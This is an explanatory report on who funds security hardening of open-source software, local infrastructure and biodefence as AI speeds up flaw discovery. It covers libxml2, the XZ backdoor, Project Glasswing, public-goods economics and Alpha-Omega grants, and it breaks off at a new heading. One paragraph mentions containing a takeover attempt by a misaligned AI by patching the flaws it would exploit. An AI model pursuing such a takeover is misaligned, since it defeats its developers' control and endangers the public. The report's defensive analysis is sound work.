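# Who pays to harden society against AI-enabled attacks: funding and ownership of shared defences

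## What hardening is and who could pay for it

Hardening is work that makes systems and populations harder to attack, quicker to repair and less damaged when an attack succeeds. Some of the systems that need it have almost nobody maintaining them. Libxml2, for example, is a software library (a ready-made part that programmers build into their own products) for reading XML, a common format for structured data. Its first author, Daniel Veillard, released it in 2000 under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. Apple made it a core part of its operating systems, and Google and Microsoft later adopted it. By 2025 a single unpaid volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer, was maintaining it and spending several hours a week on reports of security flaws. The project appears to have received about $11,000 in total, including a single $10,000 donation from Google (Brockmeier, 2025, *Libxml2's "no security embargoes"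 policy*).

Wellnhofer announced his resignation in September 2025. In *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, he offered only to fix regressions (faults introduced by a new version) until the end of the year. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reproduces the notice that later appeared in the project's repository: "It is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data." But Chavero and Daniel Garcia Moreno became the library's maintainers on 9 December, as Chavero told developers of the PostgreSQL database in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*.

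A maintainer reviews, repairs and releases an open-source project, often without pay. Chavero and Garcia Moreno maintain the upstream version of libxml2, the original from which all other users take their copies. Those copies diverge from the original over time. A reader of Brockmeier's article compared Apple's published copy with the upstream release it was based on and found 448 kilobytes of differences, most of them unexplained. A repair to Apple's copy protects Apple's customers, whereas a repair made upstream is available to everyone.

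Other projects are in the same position as libxml2. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Vlad Korsunsky, technology chief of the security firm Tenable, told Higgins that one-person projects are common because many begin with somebody solving a problem of their own, and "nobody really plans for it to become business-critical". The best-known example of the danger is XZ Utils, a compression library also maintained by one volunteer. Strangers pressured him into handing over control and then planted a backdoor, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*.

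Shared software of this kind is the first of three fields where the question of who pays comes up. The second is locally run infrastructure, meaning waterworks, hospitals, schools and town offices. Each has its own computers and often nobody whose job is to defend them. The third is biodefence. *Resilience in the age of AI*, which Zaremba wrote for the OpenAI Foundation, divides that work into three parts: keeping dangerous expertise, equipment and materials away from attackers; spotting outbreaks early; and having protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics) ready. In each field much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing, which is why economists call such defences public goods.

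### What AI changes

Serious software flaws used to go undiscovered for years because few people had the skill to find them. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

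Anthropic sells access to its models, so its claims about them deserve some caution. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which suggests the flaws were real. Other companies' researchers are finding old flaws too. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* describes one in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. The flaw had existed since 2014, and OpenAI and a team of researchers discovered it in 2026.

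Attackers can run the same search. The security specialist Joseph Perry told IT Brew that if only time and complexity stood in their way, those obstacles now turn into "a compute bill". Attackers may not need to search at all. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues about a flaw. That would weaken the usual embargo, under which finders and maintainers keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready.

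Defenders have one advantage because a few companies have the most capable models first. Those companies can use the models to find flaws in important software and help fix them before equally capable models reach everyone else. Some plans for limiting a takeover attempt by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, also use this head start. The hope is that earlier, weaker systems will already have fixed the flaws the AI would need to exploit.

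All this depends on repair keeping up with discovery, and so far it hasn't. Before a reported flaw is repaired, someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether it is real, new and urgent. Anthropic's public dashboard of what its models find in open-source code listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94%) to be real. That rate overstates how many of the reports are useful to a maintainer, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to bother fixing.

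A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft shows how much work triage can spare volunteer maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* puts the starting number at 9,791. The companies removed duplicates, sorted the rest by machine, had security specialists check what remained, and attached a proposed fix to every report. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. Six projects is a small sample, but the process relied on specialists whom someone other than the maintainers had to pay.

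The next step is remediation, which means writing, testing and releasing a fix and getting it installed, and it can stall at any of these points. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, where a project has fixed its working code but the fix is missing from a version it has released. Users must also install a fix once it is released. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari) reports an exercise in which IBM and Red Hat considered a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool for exchanging data between Java programs. They estimated that 285,000 applications could be running a vulnerable version and that fixing them separately would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. The figures come from a model, and Red Hat's business is supporting open-source software, so they are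 best read as a rough indication that most of the labour falls on users after the maintainer has finished.

### Two senses of ownership

Owning a system can mean controlling it, which includes deciding what goes into it and who may use it. It can also mean being responsible for repairing it. A bank that writes its own payment software owns it in both senses. A town with a waterworks usually does too, though it may not have the money for repairs.

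Businesses seem to patch flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that business customers had used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many flaws the businesses left unpatched or how serious the 2,100 were. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually had to wait for volunteers.

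The maintainers of libxml2 control the upstream code, but the licence offers it "as is", with no promise of repair. The developer Mike Hoye has proposed that projects state in writing that "access to code is no promise of access to people". Wellnhofer thought the responsibility lay with the companies that had built a volunteer's library into their products. Brockmeier accepts that they neglected it, but points out that open-source advocates spent years urging companies to trust this sort of project.

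Some systems have no active owner in either sense. Coopersmith (2025), in *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2*, warned that libxslt, a sister library which Wellnhofer had also given up, had three unfixed security issues and no active maintainer. A volunteer later stepped in, but nobody had been obliged to. Similarly, in biodefense, no one owns a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, and no company has a duty to develop it.

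### The possible payers

If no one has a duty to pay for hardening, it gets funded only when someone has another reason to pay. Users are the people and organisations that run the software or depend on the service. Vendors are the companies that build shared code into products they sell. The table lists both with four other possible payers.

| Payer | What it gains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
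| Users | Fewer break-ins and outages | Knowledge of which components they depend on, and an easy way to pool money |
| Vendors | Safer products and fewer emergency repairs | A reason to fund work that rivals get for free |
| Governments | Public safety and working services | Budgets that outlast a change of priorities |
| Frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) | Customers, goodwill, less harm from misuse of their models | Control over whether anyone installs a fix |
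| Philanthropists | Progress on a chosen cause | Power to compel anybody, and money for permanent upkeep |
| Insurers | Fewer and smaller claims | A say over code that no policyholder controls |

Funders sometimes pool their money. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS contributed $2.5 million. The stated aim was to help projects keep up with AI-generated reports of new flaws, so some of the companies whose models produce these reports are also helping to pay for handling them.

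### How to read a funding announcement

For Project Glasswing, the April 2026 programme that introduced Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits and donations are different kinds of support, so a combined figure of $104 million for defence would be misleading.

The $4 million is cash, which can pay a maintainer's wages or an outside specialist to do triage. Anthropic lists $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two efforts to secure open-source software, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) gives the same split. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, through which part of the money passed.

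Usage credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models and can't be spent on anything else. After the trial period, Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. At those prices, $100 million buys four trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic's own cost is what it spends on computing, which could be well below the list price. The credits cover use by the whole programme, whose launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they don't all go to organisations that need financial help.

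Credits still have value. Zemlin argues that free access is the only way to get such tools widely adopted, and he reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who was initially sceptical, now finds some AI-written patches "pretty good". If that holds up, credits can fund part of the work of fixing flaws as well as finding them. But someone still has to review the patches, and credits do not pay for that person's time.

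This report also distinguishes between commitments, which are what funders promise, disbursements, which are what they pay out, and outcomes, which are what becomes safer as a result. Anthropic's "up to $100 million" in credits is a commitment with a ceiling, so Anthropic could keep its word and provide much less. The $4 million in donations had been disbursed by April, when Anthropic wrote that it had made them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a post from August, again lists the $4 million as paid. It says that open-source foundations in the programme had received some credits but doesn't give an amount.

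The dashboard is the closest thing to a measure of outcomes. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. That share had roughly doubled since late May, when they had patched 97 of 1,596. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and cautions that this does not guarantee wide installation. The dashboard also covers flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source code, regardless of who paid for the repair. It cannot show what the $4 million achieved or what the partners did with their credits.

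Nearly all these numbers come from the funder. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its data on trust. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details against it once the disclosure window closes. This guards against later changes to a finding but doesn't help outsiders judge whether the finding mattered. VulnCheck, a security firm that reviewed the public ledger, recounts one maintainer's experience with five reported findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

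## Why shared defences are underfunded

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual economic definition of a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson formalised in 1954. It is non-excludable if nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it, a condition Richard Musgrave introduced in 1959. A good that meets both conditions is public even if no government provides it.

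A repair to upstream open-source code is both non-rival and non-excludable, because another million people can install it without taking anything from those who already have it, and the licence allows them to. Other defences meet these two conditions only in part. The knowledge of how to make a vaccine is non-rival, for example, but each dose can go to only one person.

A maintainer's time is what economists call a common-pool resource, such as a stock of fish. It is non-excludable because anyone can send in a report, but an hour spent on one report is unavailable for the rest. So although libxml2 was a public good, the people sending reports to its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, could use up his working week.

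### An audit that nobody buys

Suppose a security audit of a popular software library costs $200,000 and would save each of 10,000 firms $500. The audit would save $5 million in total, and an even split would cost each firm $20. But a firm that bought the audit alone would lose $199,500. If the firms try to pool their money instead, each one saves $500 whether or not it contributes $20, as long as enough others pay. Every firm therefore has the same reason not to pay, and the audit may never happen.

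Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good is worth buying. With bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with the benefit of eating it. Everybody uses the same unit of a public good, so the cost of one more unit has to be compared with its total value to everyone. It makes sense to keep buying until the two are equal. Suppose a second $200,000 audit would find subtler flaws and save each firm another $100, and a third would save each firm $15. The second should go ahead because it is worth $1 million in total, but the third is worth only $150,000, which is less than it costs.

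Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that this rule assumes taxes that do not distort people's choices. Real taxes usually do, for example by discouraging work, so a taxpayer-funded audit generally needs somewhat larger benefits to justify its cost.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what the audit is worth to each firm. If firms pay according to their benefit, each has a reason to understate it. Samuelson's *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* describes the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best level of spending.

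Economists have since designed schemes that give firms a reason to be honest, but they are impractical. Under the Groves-Clarke mechanism, each firm bids what the audit is worth to it minus its share of the cost. If the audit goes ahead, each firm receives a payment equal to the sum of everyone else's bids. A firm can't gain by lying, but with a $20 share each honest bid is $480, so the organiser would owe every firm about $4.8 million, or $48 billion in total, for a $200,000 audit. Versions without these payments waste resources in other ways.

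Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts an early objection to Samuelson's theory of public goods. Stephen Enke noted that most of what governments provide is partly rival, including hospitals, roads and even air defence. Samuelson conceded the point, replying that he had described an extreme case and expected most real examples to be a blend of public and private goods. A town waterworks is one example. Most of the benefit of defending it stays in the town, which can charge its own residents, so free-riding explains less of the neglect there than it does for open-source code. A shortage of money or expertise probably explains more.

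### Large groups and large beneficiaries

In 1965 Mancur Olson applied the same reasoning to groups of every kind, from trade unions to business lobbies. He argued that self-interested people will not work for a common interest unless their group is small or something compels or rewards them individually. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

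Olson expected large groups to do worse at providing shared goods, partly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, so any one member is less likely to gain enough to pay for the good alone. Large groups also cost more to organise. A big association that can't force people to join therefore has to offer its members a private benefit as well, such as a service that outsiders don't get.

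But a member with a large enough stake may pay for everyone. According to Olson, this happens when the member's share of the total benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit. For the audit, that threshold is $200,000 divided by $5 million, or 4%. Ten thousand equal firms would each get only 0.01%. A cloud company that stood to gain 5%, or $250,000, would buy the audit, and the other firms would get it for free. It would not buy the second audit, because 5% of its $1 million benefit is only $50,000, so the shared defence would still be underfunded.

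*Paradox of Group Size*, a reply to Olson by sociologists, argues that a larger group may need fewer contributors. If a good is non-rival, extra users don't make it more expensive, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with both the money and a strong interest in providing it.

Any of the large companies that used libxml2 could have paid a full-time maintainer, yet the project came to depend on one unpaid volunteer. One reason may be that a large user can repair its own copy, as Apple seems to have done, instead of paying for the upstream project or going without. The company then gets the protection it wants without having to negotiate with a volunteer.

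### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Audits are simple because one purchase protects everyone equally. Many other defences depend on the efforts of several people, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the problem changes with how those efforts combine. Sometimes they add up, sometimes only the smallest effort counts, and sometimes only the largest does. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the smallest-effort case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what each person contributes and X is the protection everybody gets. Varian applied these cases to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The table shows what happens when three people make efforts of 9, 8 and 2.

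| Case | Protection from 9, 8 and 2 | Examples | Whom to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 19 | Searching code for flaws; patching millions of separate computers | Whoever can do more at the lowest cost |
| Weakest link | 2 | Patching every machine on one network; local utilities; containing an outbreak | Whoever is doing least |
| Best shot | 9 | Writing a patch; inventing a vaccine | Whoever is most likely to succeed |

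Patching appears in all three rows because it has several stages. One good patch is enough for every user, so a second team gains nothing by writing the same one. Each computer that installs the patch then reduces the total harm. Within a company's network, however, an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

The value of protecting a local water utility depends on the aim. Every improvement helps reduce the number of people who lose their water, but the least protected plant matters most if the aim is to stop an attacker from shutting down any plant at all.

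Varian models participants who each decide alone how much effort to make. In the total-effort case, only the participant with the highest benefit relative to cost does anything, and the others free-ride. That participant does too little because it ignores the benefit to others. It may also be the wrong one for the job, since the organisation that cares most about a library may not be the one that can fix it most cheaply. Adding more participants of the same kind raises the ideal amount of effort but not the actual total, so a library can gain a million users without receiving any more maintenance.

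Underfunding gets worse if the participants act in turn. Someone who cares a great deal about the system may be able to go first, do nothing, and leave the work to someone who cares slightly less and will settle for a less reliable system. A company could have the same effect by making clear early on that it won't pay for a software library.

Varian finds the same free-riding in the best-shot case. With vaccines, it is also possible that even the participant with the most to gain would not gain enough to start work before an outbreak. A funder who wants a vaccine should look for the most capable team, but because nobody knows in advance which team that is, backing several is reasonable insurance.

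Defences that are only as strong as their least careful member fail for a different reason, which is that some members face higher costs than others. Members gain nothing by being more careful than the least careful one, but they can't free-ride either, because slacking off lowers everyone's protection, including their own. Varian finds that if all the members are identical, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best for society.

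In a simple example, three linked water utilities gain equally from any improvement in security, but an extra unit costs two of them $1 each and the third $10, perhaps because it is remote and has no technical staff. Left alone, the third stops once another unit is worth less than $10 to it, and the others have no reason to go further. But the total cost of that unit across all three is $12, so it is worth having whenever it brings each of them more than $4. The two utilities with lower costs would therefore do better to pay part of the third's bill than to spend more on their own defences, which would achieve nothing.

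Outbreak control is similar because a disease contained in most places can still spread from a place that misses it. However, a strong health service can partly make up for a weak one, so the smallest effort matters most, but the others also count. Economists call this a weaker-link good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that, for such goods, some agreements give participants a better result than acting separately and a reason to keep to them.

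The cases also call for different legal rules. Where efforts add up, Varian would make the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply bear the costs it imposes on others. Where security depends on the weakest link, this doesn't work in general, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

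Experiments give some support to the three-way distinction. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), found that people who moved in turn behaved much as the theory implies in all three cases. People who had to choose at the same time got only part of the way to the ideal.

Varian's last model adds an attacker. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it has at stake. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, it keeps attacking and the defender has to work as hard as it can. AI that makes attacks cheaper can therefore put a defender who once deterred attackers on the losing side, unless it cuts the cost of defence by a similar proportion.

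Volunteer maintainers are at a disadvantage against attackers. A maintainer is motivated by what the library is worth to them personally, and they may earn nothing from it, while an attacker may gain access to thousands of companies. Users as a whole have far more to lose than the attacker has to gain, but this helps only if some of their money reaches the maintainer.

### When neighbours don't protect themselves

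The models so far treat the system as a single thing that works or fails. Often, though, each firm has its own system and can be harmed by weak security at other firms. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this situation, starting with airlines. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless competitor.

Suppose two firms share a network, and a break-in would cost either of them $1 million. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct break-in, and a separate 20% chance of a break-in spreading from its neighbour if the neighbour is also unprotected. Protection costs $180,000 and stops only direct break-ins.

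If its neighbour is protected, a firm that buys protection cuts its own risk from 20% to zero. That is worth $200,000, more than the $180,000 protection costs, so the firm buys. If the neighbour is unprotected, buying cuts the firm's risk from 36% to 20%, which is worth only $160,000, so the firm doesn't buy. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Either both firms buy and spend $180,000 each, or neither buys and each expects to lose $360,000. Protection is worth less to a firm with more unprotected neighbours, falling to about $21,000 with ten.

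These firms want to do whatever their neighbours do, whereas free-riders do less when others do more. This gives a funder some leverage. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $20,000 would persuade one firm to buy protection even though its neighbour had none, and the neighbour would then buy it without a subsidy. A National Academies appendix based on Heal and Kunreuther's work describes this sort of tipping, in which a change by some firms makes protection worthwhile for all the rest. A real funder would have to know which firms to pay and roughly what the risks were.

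Kunreuther and Heal warn that insurance and liability will not necessarily get firms to the better outcome, and suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through industry associations. They group computer security and fire protection with airline baggage security, but treat vaccination as a different problem, because a person needs a vaccine less when more of their neighbours are immune.

A well-known rule for security budgets leaves out these spillovers. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information. The firm cares only about its average financial result, the possible loss is fixed, and each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For the two families of curves they examined linking spending to the chance of a breach, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss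 it would expect without the spending. Later researchers found other curves with diminishing returns for which the maximum is higher, so the 37% limit does not always hold. Even where it does, the best amount to spend can be lower, including zero.

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of losing $10 million. Its expected loss is $1 million, and the Gordon-Loeb ceiling is about $370,000. If the same breach would also cost the firm's customers and suppliers $40 million, the total expected loss is $5 million and the ceiling for society is about $1.8 million. The firm has no financial reason to spend more than $370,000 unless a law, contract or subsidy gives it one, so it can follow the rule and still spend too little from everyone else's point of view.

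### Why people pay anyway

Many companies fund open-source software, although the zero contribution thesis implies that almost none would. Laboratory evidence also goes against the thesis. In a typical experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten students receive €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each euro contributed returns only 20 cents to the giver, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Yet contributions usually reach 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group.

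Contributions in public goods experiments decline when the same people play repeatedly and rise when the players can talk face to face. A student deciding how to use €10 is in a very different position from a company setting its security budget, but the pattern is discouraging for the maintenance of shared defences, which needs money every year from users who mostly never meet.

Companies also have more specific motives, most obviously that they use the code themselves. A firm whose products depend on a library may save more from a fix than the fix costs, as in Olson's case of the large beneficiary. If it sends the fix upstream, it also doesn't have to reapply the change to each new version. But a company has this motive only for components it knows it depends on, and only as far as the work benefits the company itself.

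A company can also pay for a public good by tying it to something it sells. Nineteenth-century British lighthouses often worked this way. Nobody could charge a passing ship for seeing the light, but ports could collect a fee from ships that docked. Open-source businesses such as Red Hat sell support for software that anyone can copy. This arrangement is weak because a rival can sell the private part without paying for the public part. A shopping centre with free parking has the same problem if a competitor opens next door without a car park and undercuts its prices.

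Donors also give for the sake of their reputation, and some like to give. The AI and cloud companies that pooled money for open-source security in March 2026 got favourable publicity as well as safer software. Donors probably get more publicity from announcing a large gift than from paying someone's salary for a tenth year, and more from funding famous projects than from funding the obscure ones those projects depend on.

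Some defences are better described as club goods, which are non-rival but excludable, like a film in a half-empty cinema. Early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing is roughly of this kind, although computing capacity limits how many can use it. Members have a reason to join because outsiders don't get the benefit. But as the economist James Buchanan explains in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, keeping anyone out of a pure public good is inefficient because adding another user costs nothing. If a club kept a finished security patch for its members, outsiders would stay exposed even though the club could protect them at no extra cost.

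### Crowding out and self-government

If private donors already pay for part of a defence, public money might replace theirs, which economists call crowding out. In theory it could be complete, because a donor who cares only that a maintainer gets paid can stop giving as soon as the government pays.

Most of the studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys find that government funding crowds out little or no private giving. Two studies of American public radio found that each dollar of government money reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents, so a $1 million grant would still add at least $810,000. In an experiment during a radio fundraising campaign, people pledged more after hearing about another donor's large gift. These results are only a rough guide to security funding, because software companies may be quicker than radio listeners to cut a budget when somebody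 else will pay. They do suggest that fear of crowding out is a poor reason for a government to withhold funding.

Ostrom's work challenges Olson more directly. She studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, often without private ownership or central government control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a family could send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Successful groups tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions and that members could help change, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small.

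Most of Elinor Ostrom's cases were common-pool resources with a known set of users. The users of an open-source library are unknown and unlimited in number, and a maintainer can't penalise a company for failing to contribute. Her findings therefore give little reason to expect users to pay for the code voluntarily. A dozen neighbouring water utilities are closer to her cases, since they can see what the others are doing and can share a specialist.

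Her findings also apply to maintainers' time, because a project can make rules about that even when it can't control who uses the code. It can refuse reports that nobody has checked, or ask for a proposed fix with each one, which the GitHub and Microsoft pilot provided voluntarily. Such rules protect the hours a maintainer already has but don't fund additional ones.

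## Cash for open-source maintainers

Companies get far more out of open-source code than they pay for it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own versions, the total would be $8.8 trillion. By comparison, the world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. The researchers combined a dataset of open-source code in companies' products with one of code on their public websites, according to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*.

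*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion around its $8.8 trillion figure. That figure also assumes that no company would buy a replacement or share the cost of one. Many would, so it is closer to an upper limit on what open source saves its users than to an estimate of what they would pay for it. The $4.15 billion figure is a better guide to what the work would cost, though it leaves out upkeep.

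The researchers also found that about 3,000 programmers had written the code that accounts for 96% of the larger figure. Paying 3,000 people $150,000 a year would cost $450 million, or about 0.01% of what the world spent on software in 2020. This suggests that the amount of money needed is a smaller obstacle than collecting it and getting it to the right people. The calculation isn't a budget, though, because the people who wrote the most valuable code don't always maintain it now.

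### Three ways to run short

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote afterwards that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the richest companies in the world used OpenSSL, so this was a clear case of free-riding.

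The problem was different for Log4j, a tool that Java programs use to record their activity. Its parent organisation, the Apache Software Foundation, already had wealthy corporate sponsors when a critical flaw in the tool came to light in December 2021. But Apache spends its sponsors' money on shared services and leaves the programming to volunteers or to people whose employers pay them, so the volunteers who worked through the nights on a fix got none of that money.

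The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 came from a shortage of trustworthy help. The attacker spent about two years doing useful work for the library's overstretched maintainer before planting it. A donation might not have prevented this, and some of the money could even have gone to the attacker, who had become a co-maintainer. The project needed a second person chosen and paid by someone reliable.

In *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*, Helen Woeste recalls that each serious hack over the past decade brought a short-lived increase in security funding. Woeste works for OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security audits of open-source projects.

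### More reports than anyone can read

In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, permanently ended the project's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. A flood of poor AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). A bounty pays the finder but leaves the maintainer to check the report. Once AI made plausible reports almost effortless to write, the prize money brought maintainers more checking work without paying them for it.

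The reports have since improved, but they are no easier to handle. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect at OpenSSF, told Poireault that maintainers have received an influx of genuine findings since spring 2026. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

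OpenSSL's security inbox used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month. By August it was receiving roughly 70. If each took two hours to check, the checking alone would have grown from 18 hours a month to 140, which is nearly a full-time job and doesn't include writing fixes.

### The companies' pooled fund

Large technology companies pool much of their cash for this work through Alpha-Omega. The fund began in February 2022 as a project associated with OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists its funders as Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. By March 2026 the fund had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. The $12.5 million announced that month for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF was therefore a large increase.

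The Linux Foundation named seven funders. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* groups them into five, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind belongs to Google. An equal split among the five would be $2.5 million each, which is the amount AWS gave.

In April, Anthropic announced a donation of the same amount to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. The amount, recipients and route all match, so the April donation is probably Anthropic's share of the March total, announced again as part of Project Glasswing. This is an inference, because the March announcement gave no full breakdown by funder. Adding the April donation to the March total to get $15 million may count the same money twice.

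Alpha-Omega is a "directed fund" inside the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega (2024) described Google, AWS and Microsoft as its continuing stakeholders and said it wanted to keep decision-making efficient. According to AWS, the investing companies work with each other, maintainers and other security specialists to direct the money to the most critical projects. The biggest users of open-source software therefore have a large say in what gets funded. They know a lot about which components matter, but they have less reason to notice a library that hospitals depend on if cloud companies don't use it.

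Much of the money also goes through established organisations. In 2024 the fund helped staff security teams at ten of them, including the Python Software Foundation and RubyGems. A project run by one volunteer often has no organisation to apply on its behalf.

Alpha-Omega paid out over $7 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. More than $3.5 million went to security engineers at major open-source foundations. Another $1.75 million went to package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download components, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 security audits. The audits averaged at most about $21,000 each, so most were probably short reviews.

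OpenSSF (2026) reports that security engagements in 2025 led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities and five new fuzzing frameworks, which test a program by feeding it large amounts of unexpected input. OpenSSF doesn't specify whether all 52 fixes came from Alpha-Omega's audits, but if they did, each cost about $24,000. That would be very cheap for fixing a bug as serious as Heartbleed but expensive for a trivial one, so we can't judge whether the money was well spent without knowing how severe the vulnerabilities were.

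Other results are harder to count but may matter more. The Rust Foundation used Alpha-Omega's money to finish introducing trusted publishing on the Rust programming language's package registry. This replaces long-lived passwords, which an attacker can steal and use to release a malicious update, with credentials that soon expire. The FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system to a version of OpenSSL supported until 2030. Some work was unfinished when Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) appeared. For example, Apache's new system for secure releases was in internal testing with six project committees.

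Published figures for Alpha-Omega's funding sometimes differ. The version of its 2024 review published by OpenSSF puts that year's grants at nearly $6 million, while the version on Alpha-Omega's own site puts them at nearly $4.5 million. For 2025, OpenSSF reports $5.8 million invested in 14 projects and mentions the audits separately. Adding the $1.25 million for audits brings the total to just over $7 million, which may explain why OpenSSF's figure differs from Alpha-Omega's.

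With its new $12.5 million, Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have the same capabilities. It also wants at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them. Even if all the money went to the 10,000 projects, each would get only $1,250 on average. The plan can work only if the fund spends on tools and specialists that many projects share, so most maintainers are unlikely to receive cash.

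Greg Kroah-Hartman, the senior Linux developer, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He was talking about the burden that AI tools place on security teams, and he looked to OpenSSF for people and projects that could help maintainers sort through the reports. An overworked volunteer who receives a grant still has to find someone qualified to share the work and persuade the project to trust that person.

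### Paying people to take the load

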